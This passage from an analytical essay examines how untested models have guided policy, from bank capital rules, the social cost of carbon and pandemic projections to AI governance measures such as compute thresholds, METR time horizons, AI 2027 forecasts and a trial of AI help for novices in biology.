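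If the second bank's borrowers really are half as likely to default, its model is right, but it must still hold 1.74% instead of 1.25%, or 40% more than the formula requires. Banks object to the floor mainly because a bank with an accurate model and low-risk loans must hold extra capital to guard against other banks' optimism. Such a bank can earn more by replacing safe loans with riskier ones that need no extra capital, an incentive the committee had introduced models to remove. The standard risk weights are also crude. Basel II's standard approach gave almost all German companies a weight of 100% because they had no agency rating.

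The objection is correct for banks with accurate models, and there may be some. In the German data, the underestimates disappeared and even reversed at the banks with the most capital. But the floor affects banks whose models give the lowest results, and the German underestimates were largest where the estimates were lowest. Supervisors have no quick way to tell a safe portfolio from an optimistic model. A bank can't escape the floor by adjusting its estimates, so the floor limits the damage from optimistic models, though it also places some burden on banks with safe portfolios.

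### The rules in December 2026

The European Union has applied the floor since January 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and is due to rise in steps to 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom plans to introduce its version on January 1, 2027, and also to reach the full floor in 2030. Banks in both places can still use approved models for many of their loans.

The United States is going further for loans and less far for trading. Its largest banks already have to calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the standard method, and meet the stricter requirement, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. So a low model estimate can't reduce a bank's requirement below the standard amount. In March 2026 US regulators proposed to abolish the model-based calculation and give these banks a single, more detailed set of standard rules.

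Under the US proposal, banks could no longer use internal models to set capital for loans or for operational risks such as fraud. They could still use them for trading risks if supervisors approved the models for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The proposal would not apply the output floor to those models, unlike the EU and UK rules (compared in Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*). Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* says other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules.

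The US rules were not yet final on December 1, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

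## Why untested models are used, and whether judgement alone does better

US regulators now want to stop banks from using their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans, 22 years after the Basel Committee agreed to allow it. The models in the last six sections came into use in different ways, which partly explains why so few people tested them first.

### How the models came to be relied on

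A 2008 court ruling pushed US agencies to put a dollar value on carbon emissions, and their cost-benefit analyses needed a single figure rather than a wide range. Metcalf and Stock call the National Research Council's 2009 study "unsatisfactory" because it gave values from $1 to $100 a ton without choosing one. The council had described the evidence fairly, but the White House wanted one number, and its working group produced it. Credit ratings spread through regulation in a similar way. Regulators who wanted banks to hold less capital against safer bonds needed a measure of safety, and they used the ratings that rating agencies were already selling.

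In March 2020, cases were doubling every few days, and nobody could have tested a projection of the whole epidemic before deciding whether to act on it, so ministers could reasonably use an untested model. The central banks that adopted the *Nature* damage function have less of an excuse, because they faced no such emergency and a routine check would have exposed the problem with the Uzbek data.

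In the credit cases, the people who knew the models best gained from leaving them unchanged. Issuers paid the rating agencies and wanted high ratings, and German banks needed less capital when their default estimates were low.

Sometimes a modeler reported a range, but only one figure from it became famous. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto by 22 researchers in *Nature*, gives the Imperial team's estimate of 510,000 deaths as an example. The team had varied the reproduction number and got between 410,000 and 550,000 deaths. Even that range was too narrow, because the team's own limits for the death rate, 0.4% and 1.4%, imply about 210,000 and 750,000 deaths if 81% of people catch the virus.

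A minister would probably have acted on either of those figures, so losing the range did little harm. Losing it matters more when the decision depends on where in the range the true value lies. The working group's 2016 estimates ran from $12 to $123 a ton, with a central figure of $42. A rule that costs $60 for each ton it prevents is worth its cost at $123, but not at $42 or $12.

Saltelli and colleagues want modelers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. When three of them did this for estimates of future irrigated land, the results varied more than fivefold. They also warn that detail can hide ignorance. The US Department of Energy's later model of the Yucca Mountain waste store had 286 sub-models, but the time water would take to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. This is good advice, though their manifesto supports it with examples rather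 than a test, and varying the equations helps only if the modeler thinks of the right one.

### Decisions changed and decisions justified

Saltelli and colleagues complain that politicians often use models to support plans they have already made. This is hard to detect, because a model can reverse the result of an analysis without affecting the decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes an EPA rule on car emissions that would cost $350 billion and bring $280 billion of benefits, before counting climate benefits. Adding the social cost of carbon turned the $70 billion net cost into a net benefit of $100 billion. But the EPA might have issued the rule anyway. Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, the social cost of carbon had never been the deciding factor in a major regulation.

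The social cost of carbon helped decide the Colorado court case over a coal lease. The first Trump administration's cut to it looks more like justification, since most of the cut came from choices that needed no new evidence. Much of the Biden administration's increase also came from discounting, although EPA was following the National Academies' advice.

Early runs of the Imperial simulation helped to turn the British government away from mitigation, but the government had largely changed course by the time Report 9 came out.

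Credit models had the most direct effect, because the rules turned their output into capital requirements without anyone making a new decision. A minister can ignore a projection of deaths, at some political risk, but a bank needed much less capital for a AAA tranche than for a BBB one, whatever its supervisor thought of the rating. A tool meant to support decisions then comes close to determining them, which gave regulators the strongest reason to test these models before writing them into the rules.

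### Where testing is possible

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, divide forecasting problems into two kinds. In "weather-like" tasks, forecasters use the same model hundreds of times and soon learn how accurate it was. In "climate-like" tasks, the outcome arrives long after the model has gone out of use, or the question comes up only once. Forecasting weekly COVID-19 deaths was weather-like, while forecasting the damage from 4°C of warming is climate-like. One model can involve both kinds of task. For example, a supervisor can compare a bank's default estimates with actual defaults each year, but can't check its estimate of losses in the worst year of a thousand this way.

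Thompson and Smith call the imaginary world in which a model is perfect "model-land". People are in model-land when they treat the share of simulations that end in disaster as the real chance of disaster. S&P's model of credit spreads is an example of the danger, because the real spread soon went beyond anything the model produced in 10 million simulated years.

Adding detail to a model does not necessarily improve it. In chaotic systems such as the weather, a tiny error in the starting conditions can grow until the forecast is useless. This is called the butterfly effect, and forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Thompson and Smith argue that a small error in the equations can do similar harm, and that running the model many times doesn't solve this because every run contains the same error. They call this the hawkmoth effect.

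They recommend repeated tests on new data for weather-like tasks. For climate-like tasks, they want experts to judge how far the model is likely to be wrong and to publish that judgment with the result. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its climate models gave a 90% range for temperatures in 2100, but the panel judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside that range. This moved roughly a quarter of the probability outside the models' range. Nobody can check this judgment until 2100 either, but readers can see and dispute it. The US working group published no such judgment with its $123 figure.

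### Pindyck's answer to "better than no model"

People who defend untested models say that officials have to decide anyway, and that a model at least has its assumptions written down, while without one officials would rely on guesses nobody can inspect.

Pindyck accepts that this might be true if modelers were honest about the limits of their models, but he thinks they often aren't. He compares climate-economy models with the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report that warned the world would soon run out of resources. He thinks the report's argument ignored basic economics, since scarcity raises prices and people then use less or find substitutes. In his view, it persuaded people partly because it came from a computer. He says climate-economy models are better, but that their users trust them for a similar reason.

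Pindyck also argues that these models add little to the assumptions put into them. Nordhaus had estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Stern's work implied more than $200, mainly because they chose different discount rates. Pindyck concludes that once you have picked a discount rate, you hardly need the model. That goes too far, since Barrage and Nordhaus nearly doubled their estimate by using a steeper damage curve. But at high temperatures the damage curve is also largely a matter of judgment, so Pindyck's broader point still holds.

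Pindyck would rather ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe is and put their answers into a calculation that anyone can follow. He tried this in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). He emailed 6,833 researchers who had written highly cited work on climate change, and about 9% gave usable answers. They estimated the chance that climate change would reduce world output in 50 years' time by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They also said how fast emissions would grow under current policies, how much slower they would have to grow to rule out a loss of 20% or more, and what discount rate to use. Then

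social cost of carbon = value today of the losses avoided / tons of emissions avoided

with future tons discounted in the same way as future money.

In one of Pindyck's illustrations, an imaginary expert expects an average loss of about 5% of output, including a 9% chance of losing a fifth or more. Ruling out those severe losses cuts the average to 2.3%. If the economy grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, the benefit is worth 1.18 times a year's world output. To get it, emissions must shrink by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, which avoids the equivalent of 33.3 years of current emissions. For a world that produces $75 trillion and emits 36 billion tons a year, the result is

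(1.18 × $75 trillion) / (33.3 × 36 billion tons) ≈ $74 a ton

The real experts' answers implied $200 or more. Climate scientists averaged about $300 and economists about $170. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100, still at least twice the official estimate of the time. The experts disagreed so much that he declined to give a single estimate or even a narrow range.

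That is candid, but it leaves a regulator in the same position as the National Research Council did in 2009. The survey also has weaknesses. More than nine in ten of the people Pindyck contacted gave no usable answer, and those most worried about climate change may have been more likely to reply. He could not interview respondents, so he could not check that a climate scientist understood a question about economic output. His figure is also not quite comparable with the official one, because his is an average over all the emissions that must be cut to avoid a severe loss, while the official figure is the harm from a single extra ton.

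Metcalf and Stock object that an official panel of experts would be open to political pressure, because governments tend to choose members to represent a range of views. They also thought that Pindyck would forbid the experts to use climate-economy models, but he had written that they could. Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggest a compromise in which experts' answers set the models' parameters. None of these proposals makes the estimates easier to test, and we don't know whether Pindyck's experts are more accurate than DICE.

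### How well experts forecast the pandemic

The pandemic provides better evidence on expert judgment. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modelers and doctors in April 2020, along with 2,086 members of the public. Each person made four predictions about the end of the year and, for each, gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about a quarter of the ranges would have missed the answer.

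| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that missed | Public's ranges that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

The experts were overconfident and the public was much worse, including those who scored highest on a numeracy test. The experts did best on the British death rate, perhaps because they knew the published estimates. Report 9 had estimated the rate at 9 per 1,000 three weeks earlier, so the experts' judgment may have depended partly on the kind of modeling it is supposed to replace.

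The survey recruited its experts through social media and asked for quick answers, so it doesn't show how well a government's advisers would have done after a week's work. All four questions were about the same epidemic. Only the number of deaths was observed directly, and Recchia and colleagues worked out the other three outcomes from Imperial's later estimates of the death rate.

American modelers made a similar mistake. In mid-March 2020, 18 of them predicted how many cases the United States would have reported by March 29. Their combined 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number was 139,061. They did better on the more important question of how many people would die by the end of the year. Their range reached 1.2 million and contained the actual count of about 380,000, whereas the range from IHME's curve three weeks later was too low. The predictions come from surveys that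 McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran from February to May, when few modelers were publishing forecasts. Each expert's answers counted equally in the combined ranges.

Experts outside epidemiology also tend to be overconfident. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave about 5,000 ranges for quantities in their own fields, meaning 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. In every study, fewer than 90% did. Weather forecasters are an exception, probably because they find out the next day whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were also more overconfident. The experts a minister hears from may therefore be more overconfident than their colleagues.

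### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of predictions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. He insisted that the expert and the formula have the same information, and that researchers test the formula on cases they had not used to build it. The formulas were nearly always at least as accurate as the experts. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes later reviews that reached the same conclusion. In one that covered psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, the formulas' advantage was consistent but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

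Meehl's formulas had all passed a test on new cases, unlike most of the models in the earlier sections. This limits how far the evidence supports models in general, although people sometimes use it to defend them. The formulas also came from records of many similar people. Mellers and colleagues point out that an analyst trying to predict the effects of the Syrian civil war has only one Syrian civil war to study. Someone predicting the effects of 4°C of warming likewise has only one world to study.

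People can get better at answering such questions when someone scores their forecasts. Mellers and Tetlock were part of a team that used volunteers to win a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition four years running. Short training courses improved accuracy by 6% to 11%, and volunteers who discussed questions in teams did better than those who worked alone. But most of these questions had answers within a reasonable time, so the method isn't much help in predicting the climate in 2100.

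In epidemics, neither models nor expert judgement always forecasts better. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) asked 15 Ebola specialists which districts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have new cases the following month. The specialists' combined forecast scored about as well as two mathematical models. The models were better at ranking districts by risk, while the specialists expected small outbreaks in too many places. The specialists also put the chance of more than 20 cases in Beni in January 2020 at zero, but Beni had 22.

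Munday and colleagues also describe two earlier COVID-19 forecasting contests, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain. People forecast cases more accurately than the models did, but deaths less accurately. The models in the US Forecast Hub also did better on deaths than on cases.

### What "no model" would have meant

Whether an imperfect model is better than none depends on what people would have used instead. For US agencies after 2008, the alternative was to count climate damage as zero, which was worse than almost any published estimate. But the estimate didn't have to come from DICE, since Pindyck's survey would have served the purpose too.

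In March 2020, the British government could have estimated deaths with a one-line calculation instead of a simulation. The calculation gives nearly the same death toll as CovidSim, and a minister can see at once which of its numbers are doubtful. Pindyck's case for simple models is strongest here. But officials still needed something more detailed to compare household quarantine with closing schools, which experts would have struggled to do unaided.

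For weekly death forecasts, the alternative to using a model was to assume that next week would be like last week. About a third of the models that Cramer and colleagues scored did no better than that assumption.

The case for using untested models is weakest for credit ratings. If the top tranche of a CDO had not been rated AAA, a bank would have needed far more capital to buy it, and some other investors would not have been allowed to buy it. Many of those tranches would probably have gone unsold, and investors would have avoided some of the losses. Here an imperfect model did more harm than having none, because the rules relied on its ratings even though it had not been validated.

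Thompson and Smith describe an aid network that tries to release money before a disaster strikes and has 72 hours to decide. The network can act on heatwave forecasts for Pakistan because they are reliable several days ahead. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecasts to contain almost no useful information. They plan to tell the network this and advise it to decide on other grounds.

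## Numbers already used to govern AI

Officials who regulate AI often have no reliable forecast either, and must decide which models need scrutiny before anyone knows what those models can do. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the amount of computation that goes into a model. Evaluators measure the length of the tasks it can finish, and forecasters use both figures to estimate when AI will take over AI research, but none of these numbers measures harm directly.

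### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to an AI model. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets it at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set it at 10²⁶. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked.

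A developer can estimate the computation from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so

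6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's. A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

EU law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. California defines a "frontier model" by computation alone. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic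 risks.

Computation appeals to lawmakers because developers can calculate it before training ends and more of it has usually produced more capable models. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The EU's threshold was low enough to cover GPT-4, the strongest model of 2023, while no known model had reached Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ when he signed his order. Neither figure came from data linking computation to harm. In 2024 the governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support them.

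DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provided evidence for Hooker's view. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. V3 nevertheless matched or beat Llama 3.1 on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version that came close in mathematics and coding to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available.

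Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate it falls tenfold in 27 months, so performance that took 10²⁵ operations in early 2024 would take only 10²⁴ by mid-2026. Models can also perform better by using more computation on each answer, which the threshold doesn't count because it happens after training.

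The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and smaller, newer models had already outperformed some of them.

A compute threshold is much like the Basel Committee's 1988 risk weights. Developers can't lower a model's compute figure by being optimistic, as the German banks did with their default estimates, but the threshold treats very different products alike. It has worked tolerably as a filter because the most capable models have generally come from the companies that spend the most on training. A regulator would have much less evidence for assuming that a model below the threshold is safe. The Commission can change the EU threshold, and a California agency must review the state's definition every year from 2027.

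### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tries to measure what a model can do instead of what went into it. Its best-known figure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method.

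METR starts with over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can grade. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it relies on estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

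P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. METR also reports the task length at which P is 80%. If b is 1, that length is a quarter of the time horizon.

Agents usually finish a task that takes people two hours in much less time, so the horizon does not describe how long they can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every such task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

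The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That shorter doubling time means horizons grow about tenfold in a year, rather than a little more than threefold.

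### How much the measurement can bear

The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had been running out of long tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. That month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

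Longer tasks solve only part of this, because METR also wanted to measure judgment, which a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but nobody can yet put it on the same scale as the coding results.

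Outsiders have reanalyzed METR's data, which it publishes along with its code. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would bias the trend.

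Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the refitted results, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the early growth in horizons easier to achieve. It does not explain the recent growth, because o3 had already passed 30 minutes in April 2025, and beyond 30 minutes the relationship is close to the one METR assumed.

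The horizon may not predict performance at work. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate suggests a horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, far below 27 hours, though the agents were improving quickly.

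*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the gap look even larger. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated horizons at 80% reliability from a general index of benchmark scores and compared them with the companies' internal figures. For the same models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also compared an estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest models with an implied figure of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

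Those ratios depend on an extrapolation that METR did not make, and on the 80% standard. An agent that completes nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours, but can't reach 80% on tasks longer than 12 minutes, is probably failing many short tasks for reasons other than their length. Some tasks may be impossible with the information supplied. If 15% are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's conclusion that the charts overstate what AI can do in ordinary research still fits other evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

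So the time horizon is good evidence that AI is improving fast at well-specified technical work. But companies and forecasters care most about how much of a researcher's job AI can do, and the time horizon is poor evidence of that.

### What METR's findings feed into

The EU and California laws do not base any duties on a time horizon. METR's work informs decisions through the companies' own safety reports and through forecasts. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could automate AI research and thought full automation unlikely. Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card, its report on the model's safety tests. To judge the model's progress on checkable tasks, METR relied mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic told it.

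METR worked without pay, which removes the rating agencies' most obvious conflict of interest, but it depended on the company for access. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more of the company's internal information. It concluded that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

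This may be the best estimate anyone outside the company could have produced, but other researchers can't check it. By contrast, the data behind the damage function from *Nature* were open enough for a professor and two students to find the fault in the data for Uzbekistan.

### AI 2027 and its equations

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and by the end of that year becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at every kind of thinking. In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. There is no public evidence that he or anyone else in government changed a policy because of it.

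Two models supported the scenario. One estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, partly by extending METR's trend to the time horizon such a coder would need. The other estimated how soon better AI researchers would follow, with AI speeding up the work at each step.

The forecast gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the one before. The reason was that an AI that can finish a task of any length has an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. But this argument doesn't show when growth would speed up or by how much.

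In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the equations. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time. The total time for n doublings is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However many doublings the coder needs, they take less than 50 months in total. Twelve doublings take 36 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, the coder would need 22 doublings, which would take 45 months. That adds only nine months, whereas steady five-month doublings would add about 50. Titotal objected that a forecast this insensitive to what AI can do today mostly reflects the choice of curve, and that the curve fitted past data badly. Eli Lifland, who had built much of the forecasting model, accepted some of the criticism and corrected errors, but still thought later doublings would come faster.

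Lifland has so far done well on the narrow question of speed. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. These numbers fit both a trend that keeps accelerating and a few jumps to faster but steady rates. An accelerating trend reaches an infinite horizon within a few years, while steady growth never does, so titotal's objection to relying on the curve stands.

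At the end of 2025, the group replaced its equations with the AI Futures Model, which used time horizons to set how much computation, adjusted for better methods, AI would need to automate coding. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. For uplift, they extrapolate the gain above normal speed. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast and the gain doubles every year, they will work twice as fast after one year, three times as fast after two and five times as fast after three.

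Uplift is closer than a coding benchmark to what the group wants to predict, but it is harder to observe from outside, and companies that sell AI have a stake in the result.

The group's forecasts have moved both ways:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | March 2027 in the scenario |
| End of 2025 | AI worth more to a company than its human coders | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
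| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | AI worth more than the best human AI researchers | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | The same | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

The milestones differ slightly, and the authors' medians in April 2025 were somewhat later than the scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists a faster trend in METR's data and a change of mind about the requirement among the reasons for the April revision. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the horizon that automated coding would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. That cut was a judgment and could easily have gone unnoticed inside a model.

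The November revision came from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration into a speedup of 1.7 times, and found that this was five months ahead of the original scenario. The group published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. They were right to revise if they trusted METR's figure. But a reader in government who acts on the new date is relying on an unvalidated model, whose input is an estimate with a wide range based on mostly redacted evidence.

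### Forecasts that expected too little, and some that expected too much

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares early predictions from AI 2027, a scenario many readers considered wild, with what happened. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred measure, progress on the quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Other ways of averaging gave figures from 58% to 84%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. This is weak evidence because they were grading their own scenario, but the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

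Most other forecasters had expected much less. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 people on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

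The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models far exceeded expectations on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given the actual results a chance of between 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%. An AI also reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

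These surprises came from one field over one period, and most of them happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone foresaw, so they don't establish that forecasters will always underestimate progress. But they are a reason not to leave AI forecasts to superforecasters because of their record in geopolitics.

In August 2025, Greenblatt described an error in the other direction. Greenblatt thought there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant eight-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

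Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have made both errors within two months. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's figure in November was 27 hours.

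If that comparison is fair, the forecast Cotra abandoned was better than the one that replaced it. The comparison may be unfair because the November figure comes from a harder set of tasks, and Cotra had predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon. METR had little choice about changing its measurement, but such a change can make it impossible to score earlier forecasts.

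### A laboratory test of AI help

AI companies also use test scores to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give useful help to people with basic technical training. By then, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory work, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the work.

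Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

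Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

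Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. On the main measure, the 95% interval ran from a success rate one-quarter as high with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

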